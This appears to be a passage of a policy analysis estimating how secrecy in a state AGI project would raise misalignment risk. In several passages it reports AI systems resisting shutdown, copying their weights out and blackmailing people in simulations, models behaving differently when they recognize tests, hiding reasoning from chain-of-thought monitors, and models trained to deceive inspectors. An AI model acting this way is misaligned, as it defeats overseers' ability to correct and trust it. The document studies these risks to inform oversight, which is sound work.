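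Pistillo and Stix (2025), in *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security*, advise the Pentagon and American intelligence agencies on testing AI. They say tests can reveal that a model does not behave as intended, but they know of none that can guarantee that it will. They therefore recommend something like a background check, which looks for signs of trouble such as deliberate underperformance or attempts to disable oversight. Agencies would write down the results they expect before testing, and would first use a model where mistakes do little harm. A hidden project could follow this advice, and recording expectations in advance would make it harder for a small group to explain away a bad result.

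The tests may also fail because the model recognizes them. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) say in *EvalDetectBench* that leading models can often tell when they are being tested. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites evidence for and against this concern. An outside evaluator declined to assess a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognize the test. But Knecht and colleagues (2026) found that when models say they are being tested, it has little effect on what they do.

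Suppose a model recognizes 90% of the simulated tasks as simulated and behaves perfectly in those. The staff would need 300,000 tasks instead of 30,000 to have the same chance of seeing the fault, and they could probably run that many. If the model recognized every task, they would not see the fault however many they ran.

A hidden project could partly address this. Li and colleagues have released their benchmark, so the project's staff could use it to measure how recognizable their own tests are. They could also examine the model's internal activity. Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognized a test, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved in the test as it did with real users. Most outsiders lack the access to do this.

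Developers can also read a model's chain of thought, the text it writes while working through a problem, but this check is becoming less reliable. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all disclosed signs that their newest models are harder to monitor this way. Some models can now do more of their reasoning without writing it down, and what a model does write may not reflect how it reached its answer. Penalizing a model for writing down bad intentions can make the problem worse, because the model may learn to leave them out and still act on them.

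The problem may be less serious than it sounds. OpenAI says its findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra is less likely than Sol to break safety and security restrictions overall. But when developers can learn less from reading a model's reasoning, they need other methods more, along with people who know how to use them.

Hiding a project may also create an alignment problem. Pistillo and Stix warn that a model could secretly pass government data to the press or its developer if it judged that its user was breaking the principles it had learned. If a state stole a model from a known company, the model might expose the project even if it were well aligned. The state would probably retrain it to keep quiet, and perhaps to deceive inspectors. One of Kokotajlo's readers asked whether anyone can make a system serve a small group without making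 it misaligned in general. The answer is uncertain, but developers would find it harder to trust reports from a system they had trained to deceive others.

### How much scrutiny would hiding remove?

Known developers already limit what outsiders can check. Davies and Bearman propose five measures of how well people can monitor a model's reasoning, such as how readable it is and how much harmful behavior a monitor misses. They found that every measure had been published by at least one company, but that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had each left at least one unpublished. The companies mostly rely on private tests, which outsiders struggle to repeat. Davies and Bearman want qualified outsiders to see the raw reasoning and details of the model's design.

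The effect of hiding a project therefore depends on how open it would otherwise have been. Hiding would remove nearly all the reviewers from a project that followed Kokotajlo's plan. It would remove far fewer useful reviewers from a project that let outsiders see only finished answers and a summary of its own tests. The number of reviewers can also be misleading, because forty employees who can read the raw reasoning, inspect the training data and alter the model may find faults that thousands of outside users would miss.

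Public scrutiny also does not always lead to a repair. OpenAI disclosed that Astra's reasoning had become substantially harder to monitor. The disclosure attracted critical press coverage and questions from Senator Chris Van Hollen, but OpenAI still released the model. Davies and Bearman conclude that damage to a company's reputation may not be enough to protect this kind of monitoring. Still, a developer that expects questions from a senator has a reason to look for good answers beforehand, and a hidden project would lack that reason.

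### Could state control make up for it?

A hidden project could use automated researchers and published work, but these would help least with judging an unfamiliar system. State control might offer other advantages. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) considers what would happen if Western countries merged their efforts to build AGI. Western companies would stop racing one another, and pooling their chips might give the United States a longer lead over China, which it could use to pause when the risks became serious. A single project would also have fewer systems to protect from theft and could rely on government security.

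Forethought, a research group, questions how large these gains would be. Teams inside a single project can still compete, and China might respond by speeding up and trying harder to steal the weights. A government that had justified the merger by the need to beat China might also find it politically difficult to pause. And competition can improve safety, because rival companies examine each other's systems and publish safety research to look responsible. Forethought's best guess is that merging would do more harm than good, mainly by concentrating power, but it stresses that this guess could easily be wrong.

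Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, asks how the US government could take over AGI development more safely, without taking a position on whether it should. She sees an advantage in a single set of thresholds for pausing, which a less careful domestic competitor could not undermine. She proposes that any employee could stop a training run immediately, but that longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people.

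Under Hastings-Woodhouse's rules, the developers would have to present a safety case to a board of technical experts before each major step, such as using a new model internally or giving it more access. The board would then vote and could refuse permission. Hastings-Woodhouse admits that nobody may be able to write a convincing safety case for very advanced systems in time, so the rules would probably force the project to pause.

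Hiding the project would leave some of these gains intact and remove others:

| Possible gain from state control | What remains if the project must hide |
|---|---|
| No race between domestic companies | All of it, if the state or a treaty has stopped them |
| A longer lead from pooling chips | Little, because moving so many chips could reveal the project |
| Better protection against theft | Most of it, since thieves must also find the project |
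| One set of thresholds for pausing | The thresholds, but leaders who fear discovery may ignore them |
| Employees who can halt training | Most of it for short halts |
| A board that can refuse permission | Little, unless the leaders choose to obey it |
| Auditors and protected whistleblowers | Only those inside the project |

The safety gains that a hidden project would lose are mostly the ones that force leaders to listen. The board Hastings-Woodhouse proposes would get its power from an act of Congress, and she suggests drawing members from independent groups such as METR. She also wants an inspector general and stronger legal protection for whistleblowers. A hidden project could set up the same internal structure, but it would lack this outside support.

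A government with a known project can also warn other countries about dangers it finds. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that if the American project paused because of a serious danger, the government should tell China, provide evidence if possible and begin work on a treaty. The staff of a hidden project might discover the same danger first, but their government could not present the evidence without revealing the project.

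Secrecy could also cause hidden projects to misjudge how fast they need to work. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that several Manhattan Project scientists later blamed some of their lack of caution on inaccurate estimates of German and Soviet progress. A state that is cheating on a treaty may assume that others are cheating too. Because it would have trouble checking, it might rush to beat projects that do not exist.

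### Failures that people cannot correct

An AI system might resist being shut down, unlike the P-reactor, which Du Pont could shut down after its faulty start-up. Pistillo and Stix cite controlled simulations in which models tried to sabotage their shutdown mechanism, copy their weights to what they took to be outside servers, or blackmail the people who planned to replace them. Many of these experiments gave the model a conflicting goal, but there is preliminary evidence of similar behavior without one. Pistillo and Stix think scheming by current models may not be an imminent danger, and are more concerned about future systems with more ability and access.

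Failures outside the laboratory have so far been easier to handle. OpenAI moved to contain the agents that attacked Hugging Face and later tested its new model for the same behavior. But any failure that a system concealed would be missing from this record, so the record cannot rule out such failures.

Failures that an AI system hides and defends could matter even if they were rare. Suppose that a project's training produces 20 serious failures, and that each has an independent 5% chance of being of this kind. The chance of at least one is then about 64%. The developers may still catch it while the system is too weak to resist, so it matters how many people are looking and how early.

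Concealment could also make an ordinary failure harder to correct, because the victims would not know whom to contact. A fault that a known project could fix within days might spread further before anyone dealt with it.

The argument is therefore strongest for a hidden project whose system is both unlike any public model and capable enough to resist its developers. With a weaker system, the staff could probably correct their oversights later.

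### How much computing power could a state hide?

A shortage of computing power might keep a hidden project from building the more dangerous kind of system. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) estimate how much computing power a state could hide. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the others. That would leave roughly a million unaccounted for, which is a very rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

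A real hidden project would probably be much smaller. Koopmanschap and Barten measure size in H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. A site with 10,000 of them draws about 10 megawatts and usually needs large cooling equipment that satellites can see. A site with 1,000 can use the same kind of chillers as hospitals and hotels, so it is much harder to recognize. A state that carefully hid its cooling might keep a bigger site secret, and Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. They caution that the 10,000 figure rests on a single analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

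A state might also be able to hide the electricity supply. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 H100s need about 130 megawatts. The reactors on some aircraft carriers can generate that much, so Scher and Thiergart think a state might produce it in secret. They also estimate that the work chips do per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year, in which case the same computing power would need only about 32 megawatts after three years.

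Whether this is enough depends on how much computation a dangerous system needs, and the experts who have drafted treaties disagree about the amount. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, four of which would ban training above a set number of operations. The limits range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷, a thousandfold difference. The following table assumes that each chip completes 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second.

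| Operations needed | Time with 10,000 H100s | Time with 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10²⁵ | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10²⁷ | 8 years | 9.5 months |

If a dangerous system needs only 10²⁵ operations, a hidden site of either size could train one before inspectors had much time to look. If it needs 10²⁷, the smaller site would take eight years and, at a discovery hazard of 5% a month, would have less than a 1% chance of staying hidden that long. The larger site would have about a 62% chance of staying hidden until it finished. A state that stole the weights of a finished model could skip most of the training and use its chips to run the model or train it further.

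When chips are scarce, safety work also delays training more. Tests, monitoring and automated researchers all need computing power that could otherwise go into training. If the larger site reserved a fifth of its chips for safety, the 10²⁷ run would take about 12 months instead of 9.5, and the chance of staying hidden would fall from 62% to 55%.

Scarce computing power may not hold back a hidden project for long, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable systems with fewer operations. If the number of operations needed halved every year, a system that would take 10,000 H100s eight years to train today would take them one year if training began three years from now. Scher and colleagues, who count covert state projects among the ways their treaty could fail, would therefore also restrict research that contributes to frontier AI. This would slow a hidden project too, unless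 its own researchers found the more efficient methods themselves.

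## How much more misalignment risk?

No published study seems to have measured how much secrecy adds to the risk of misalignment. Researchers could hardly run one, because they would need to compare multiple hidden frontier projects with known ones. Experts have guessed the risk in whole scenarios, but those scenarios differ in much besides secrecy. Any figure for secrecy alone depends on assumptions, some of which matter far more than others.

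### The nearest guesses

Kokotajlo put numbers on his prediction about a secret AGI project. In a note to *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, he describes full alignment and five kinds of misalignment:

- Type 1: the system has some goals it should not have and lacks some that it should.
- Type 2: it has the right goals but would lose them if its circumstances changed.
- Type 3: its version of the goals differs from its creators' version in a way that later turns out to matter.
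- Type 4: it has exactly the intended goals, but they have disastrous effects that its creators did not foresee.
- Type 5: it does what its creators wished, but they were selfish or reckless.

He then guesses 35% for "Type 0", 15% each for Types 1 and 2, 5% each for Types 3, 4 and 5, and 15% for "Type 6". These add up to 95%, and his list has no Type 0 or Type 6. If Type 6 means full alignment, he puts the chance of a misaligned system at 80%. If Type 0 means full alignment, Types 1 to 5 add up to only 45%, and it is unclear what Type 6 is. The first reading fits better, because he also calls misalignment the most likely outcome. Under Types 4 and 5 the system has the goals its developers intended, so neither is misalignment in the narrower sense.

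Kokotajlo also sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even in a much more open world, according to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of his interview in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. That world is "Plan A", described in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026). In it, the United States and China agree to slow AI development and check each other's data centers, and developers publish nearly all their research. Superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

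Factors other than secrecy could explain some or all of the gap between these guesses. Plan A also adds ten years of preparation and a treaty between the main rivals, and either could lower the risk without any openness. The guesses also concern different outcomes, because a misaligned system may not cause a total catastrophe.

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety group, thinks Plan A would still be useful if governments carried it out only partly or badly. Zvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* quotes him as saying that its core of verification and very strong transparency "suffices to go pretty far". Greenblatt does not separate the effects of the two there, and a hidden project would escape both. Plan A's alternatives, which range from an all-out race to a complete shutdown, differ in speed, cooperation and safety effort as well as openness, so even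 a reliable risk estimate for each plan would not show the effect of secrecy alone.

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, rate the risk of losing control of AI in words instead of percentages. They rate it as high if the US government races for dominance, and also if private companies carry on with little regulation, much as they do now. They rate it as medium if countries hold each other back by threatening sabotage, and low if countries jointly halt dangerous development. This three-level scale is too coarse to show whether a government project would be riskier than the companies, and the government project they describe need not be secret.

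The *AI 2040 transparency plan*, a supplement to Plan A, comes closest to isolating the effect of secrecy. It compares versions of the same slowed-down AI development that differ in how open they are. In the most open version, almost all research is made public immediately. In the most closed, researchers and auditors live at a sealed data center and cannot send information out, so everyone else has to trust the auditors. A middle version lets people leave and allows redacted reports. The supplement favors the open version mainly because outsiders could then criticize the developers' safety cases. It estimates that the share of research leaked would range from about 14% in the sealed version to 67% in the open one, but it gives no comparable estimates for misalignment.

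### An estimate in five steps

With no measured effect to use, the best available approach is to start with a known project and adjust its risk:

1. Choose the risk that the known project will produce a misaligned system, for example 10%.
2. Assume that the hidden project reaches the same capability.
3. Convert the risk to odds by dividing it by the chance of avoiding misalignment. A 10% risk becomes 0.10/0.90, or about 0.11.
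4. Multiply the odds by one factor for each form of concealment: too few experts, no outside review, restricted information between teams, and the threat of discovery.
5. Convert back by dividing the new odds by one plus the new odds.

A factor of 1 means a form of concealment has no effect, and a factor of 2 means it doubles the odds. The middle case uses factors of 1.5, 1.5, 1.3 and 1.5, in the order of step 4. Their product is about 4.4, which raises the odds from 0.11 to 0.49 and the risk from 10% to 33%. The following table compares this case with a mild and a severe one. All the factors are illustrative assumptions.

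| Risk for the known project | Mild case (1.1 each) | Middle case (1.5, 1.5, 1.3, 1.5) | Severe case (2 each) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.5% | 4% | 14% |
| 10% | 14% | 33% | 64% |
| 50% | 59% | 81% | 94% |
| 90% | 93% | 98% | 99% |

The calculation multiplies odds because multiplying probabilities can give a result above 100%. A 50% risk times 4.4, for example, would be 220%. Multiplying the odds adds few percentage points when the known project is either very safe or very dangerous. In the middle case, where the factor is 4.4, the increase is largest when the known project's risk is about 32%, which makes the hidden project's risk about 68%.

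The starting risk is therefore as important as the factors, and experts disagree widely about it. Hastings-Woodhouse quotes Anthropic's view that making advanced AI safe could be anywhere from "very easy to impossible". One commenter on AI Futures Project's plan puts the chance of extinction or loss of control at 98% if the big laboratories carry on much as they have. The middle case would raise that risk only to 99.5%, so someone who accepted the 98% figure would have little reason to care whether a project was hidden.

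A comment by Nate Soares of MIRI, which Zvi reproduces, gives a related reason to doubt that openness would help much. Soares predicts that people who use AI to work on alignment will probably settle on wrong answers. If the whole field shares a blind spot, a hidden project loses less by excluding outside researchers.

Assuming equal capability may be the least realistic step. Rodriguez and Cox report the view that a covert project running on smuggled chips could not keep up with the open projects in Plan A. If so, its system would be weaker and easier to correct, and the table would exaggerate the danger. But the *AI 2040 transparency plan* accepts that publishing research would help covert projects, and a state could also steal a finished model. The table describes only the hidden projects that overcome their chip shortage.

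We can check the size of the factors by applying the same arithmetic to Kokotajlo's guesses. He puts the risk at 15% under Plan A and somewhere between 45% and 80% for a secret project, which multiplies the odds by about 5 to 23. The middle factor of 4.4 is just below that range. A lower factor seems reasonable for secrecy alone, since his comparison also includes the treaty and the ten-year delay, but this doesn't confirm our estimate.

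### How well the evidence supports each factor

Historical cases can suggest whether a factor is above 1. They hardly help with its size.

The evidence is strongest for restricted information. At Chernobyl, investigators could trace the operators' ignorance of the control rods to particular failures to warn or train them. The middle case still gives restricted information the smallest factor, 1.3, because it should count only the extra restriction that comes from hiding the project. A known project with classified methods would also keep secrets between its teams, and a small covert project could let everyone share what they know.

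There is also good evidence that outside review improves safety, mainly from Savannah River, although Soviet nuclear plants became much safer without foreign reviewers. The effect depends on how open the known project would have been, so 1.5 may be too low for a very open developer, and 1.1 may be more accurate for a secretive one.

The factor for too few experts is mostly a guess, because the evidence from biological weapons programs is about failure to make weapons, not failure to make them safely. In the earlier review model, halving the number of reviewers roughly doubled the flaws they missed. That would justify a factor of about 2 if all misalignment came from such flaws. The middle case uses 1.5 because AI agents could do some of the missing work, though nobody knows how much.

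The factor of 1.5 for the threat of discovery has the weakest support and comes from theory. Iraq rushed its crash program mainly because of a war, and the Sverdlovsk cover-up made an accident deadlier only after it had happened, so it is weak evidence about what causes misalignment. In the earlier waiting model, if leaders think a misaligned system is no worse than discovery, the odds of misalignment they accept are proportional to the monthly chance of losing everything. A known project might face a 5% monthly chance that a rival wins. Adding a 1% monthly chance of discovery would multiply the accepted odds by 1.2, and adding a 5% chance would double them.

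Setting both of these guesses to 1 leaves only outside review and restricted information. Their combined factor is 1.95, which would raise a 10% risk to 18%. About two-thirds of the increase in the middle case therefore depends on the two factors with the least evidence.

Gross's figure of nearly 15% for patent citations is the only measured effect of secrecy in any of these cases. It is closer to the mild case than to the middle one, but it does not concern safety. The Navy's reactors also suggest that some secret organizations can keep the factors close to 1, at least when they have decades to learn and outsiders know they exist.

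### Counting the same loss twice

The four forms of concealment overlap, although the calculation treats them as separate. A project that can't let a thousand academics study its model loses the same people as both experts and outside reviewers. The *AI 2040 transparency plan* lists more alignment researchers and better criticism of safety cases as two benefits of openness, and many of the same outsiders would provide both. The threat of discovery also overlaps with the other forms, since it is a reason to hire fewer people and tell each of them less.

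The effect of removing safety checks depends on how much they overlap. Suppose a known project has four checks, each of which catches half of all serious flaws. If the checks work independently, one flaw in 16 gets past all four, so removing them lets through 16 times as many flaws. If all four catch the same half, one flaw in two already gets through, so removing them only doubles the number. Removing four checks that each look equally valuable could therefore multiply the number of missed flaws by anywhere from 2 to 16.

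It is easy to double count when using historical disasters to estimate risk. An honest account of the Leningrad accident might have prevented the explosion at Chernobyl, and so might an independent regulator with all the facts, or operators who understood the control rods. We can fairly use Chernobyl as evidence for each of these protections, but we shouldn't credit each one with preventing the whole disaster and then multiply the results.

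One crude correction for overlap is to take the square root of the combined factor. This cuts the middle case from 4.4 to about 2.1. A 10% risk then rises to 19% instead of 33%, a 1% risk to 2%, and a 50% risk to 68%. The square root is an arbitrary choice, and the true overlap could be larger or smaller than it implies.

Overlap can also make the danger look smaller than it is. In the example where all four checks catch the same flaws, removing any one changes nothing because the other three still work. Someone who studied four projects, each missing a different check, would conclude that none was needed, but a hidden project could lose all four at once. This is one reason to be careful with reassuring cases such as the Navy's reactor program. Outsiders could not fully inspect it, but it had plenty of trained people, and they had little fear of discovery.

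### Factors below 1

Some effects of hiding could reduce the risk, and the estimate can include them as factors below 1.

Less competition is probably the most important of these. In the earlier example, rivals relaxed because they did not know about the hidden project, and the project's combined hazard was 4% a month, compared with 5% for a known project. This makes the fourth factor 4/5, or 0.8, instead of 1.5. With the other middle factors unchanged, a 10% starting risk would rise to 21%. A hidden project with no rivals and a 1% chance of discovery would have a factor of 0.2, and its risk would fall to 6%, though most of that reduction would come from having no rivals, not from hiding.

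Stronger security could also help, because a spy or saboteur who never hears of a project can't tamper with its training data. If this reduced the odds by a tenth, the middle case would be 30% instead of 33%. Security also makes it harder for a careless group to steal the weights, which makes the world safer but doesn't make the project's own system better aligned.

Publicity can also discourage honest testing. The *AI 2040 transparency plan* warns that complete openness might lead to "safety theater", because a company that cannot hide its results may avoid research that would make it look bad. A hidden project has no customers or journalists to worry about, so its staff might be more willing to look for embarrassing behavior. But they would still have to tell their own leaders, who might punish them for bad news.

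The commenter who gave the 98% figure thinks governments should stop researchers from publishing any AI advances, since this would slow the whole field. Another participant replied that such limits would probably make it harder for the public to judge AI risks and safety cases. Both were discussing secrecy across the field, and a single hidden project that kept reading other people's papers would hardly slow the field down.

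State control might bring further gains, such as an end to races between domestic companies. None of these possible benefits has been measured either, so they extend the range of plausible answers toward lower risk. A hidden project could be safer than its known equivalent if it had patient leaders, enough good people and rivals who didn't know about it. The evidence makes it more likely that the project would be less safe, mainly because secrecy excludes the people who would notice a fault.

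### What this does to the project's chances

A state would hide a project because it wanted a powerful system it could control. If a known project has a 10% risk of misalignment, it has a 90% chance of producing such a system. An otherwise equal hidden project has a 67% chance in the middle case, or 81% after correcting for overlap.

These figures leave out discovery. If the work takes a year and the discovery hazard is 1% a month, the project has an 89% chance of staying hidden, about a 60% chance of finishing with a system it can control, and a 29% chance of finishing with a misaligned one. At 5% a month, those chances fall to 55%, 37% and 18%. Discovery would prevent twice as many controlled systems as misaligned ones, so it makes the project a worse bet for its sponsors.

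Whether they would still go ahead depends on the risk estimate they hear and how bad they think a misaligned system would be. Suppose they think it would be five times as bad as a controlled one would be good. If they hear that the risk is 10% and believe it, using the system has an expected value of 0.9 − 5 × 0.1 = 0.4, so they should go ahead. If they hear and believe that it is 33%, the value is about −1, so they should not.

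### Would the leaders know?

Leaders of a hidden project could easily be given the wrong estimate of its misalignment risk. They can read the estimates that known developers and their critics publish, and these might be the best available to them. But those estimates are for projects with more reviewers and less fear of discovery. If the leaders adopted a published figure of 10%, they would leave out every effect of secrecy on the risk.

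The project's leaders would have to rely on their own staff to estimate the risk. The same few experts who might have missed a flaw would also be estimating how many they had missed. No outsider could tell them they were too confident, and restrictions between teams might keep the most worrying test result from whoever wrote the estimate. Concealment can therefore raise the real risk without raising the estimate that leaders see. It might even lower that estimate, since a smaller group looking for problems will report fewer of them.

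*Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* predicts that the people in charge will believe their misaligned system is aligned, partly because they will not want to think that they have been taking huge risks. The system might also be pretending to be aligned, or might not recognize its own misalignment. Kokotajlo admits that even with the openness he proposes, the same small, biased group would make the final decisions. He claims only that they would hear from a wider range of people first.

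Organizational changes can fix part of the problem. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that a government project create a team, separate from the people who manage the risks, to estimate the probability of catastrophe at each checkpoint. Technical staff would have to report to the leadership at regular intervals, whenever computing power grew by a set amount, and whenever a model showed a listed capability. Staff who disagreed with a decision could object anonymously through a representative.

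A hidden project could copy most of this. Anonymity would be difficult, though. If only three people have seen a test result, a representative can do little to hide which of them is worried. An estimate is also hard to check when the failure has never happened. A forecaster who says 10% and one who says 33% will both usually see nothing go wrong in the early stages, and the leaders may prefer the one who lets them continue.

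A channel for urgent warnings is easier to set up. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests adapting CRITIC, a system the US government created in 1959 to send urgent intelligence to the president and other senior officials. In its first year, it cut the time for critical news to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. A similar system would help if the project's leaders were slow to hear of a danger, but only once somebody in the project had recognized it.

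The states that start hidden projects may be the ones least worried about misalignment. A participant in the discussion of AI Futures Project's plan pointed out that agreeing to a joint ban takes less conviction than refusing to run a powerful system in secret when the other side might be running one. Two governments could sign a treaty while only half believing the warnings behind it, and the one that believed them less would be more likely to cheat. If its leaders thought a known project had a 1% risk of misalignment, hiding the project would raise this to 4% in the middle case. Even if they thought a misaligned system would be five times as bad as a controlled one would be good, the expected value would still be about 0.75 times that of a controlled system, so they would go ahead. The extra risk from hiding would mainly deter governments that already took misalignment seriously.
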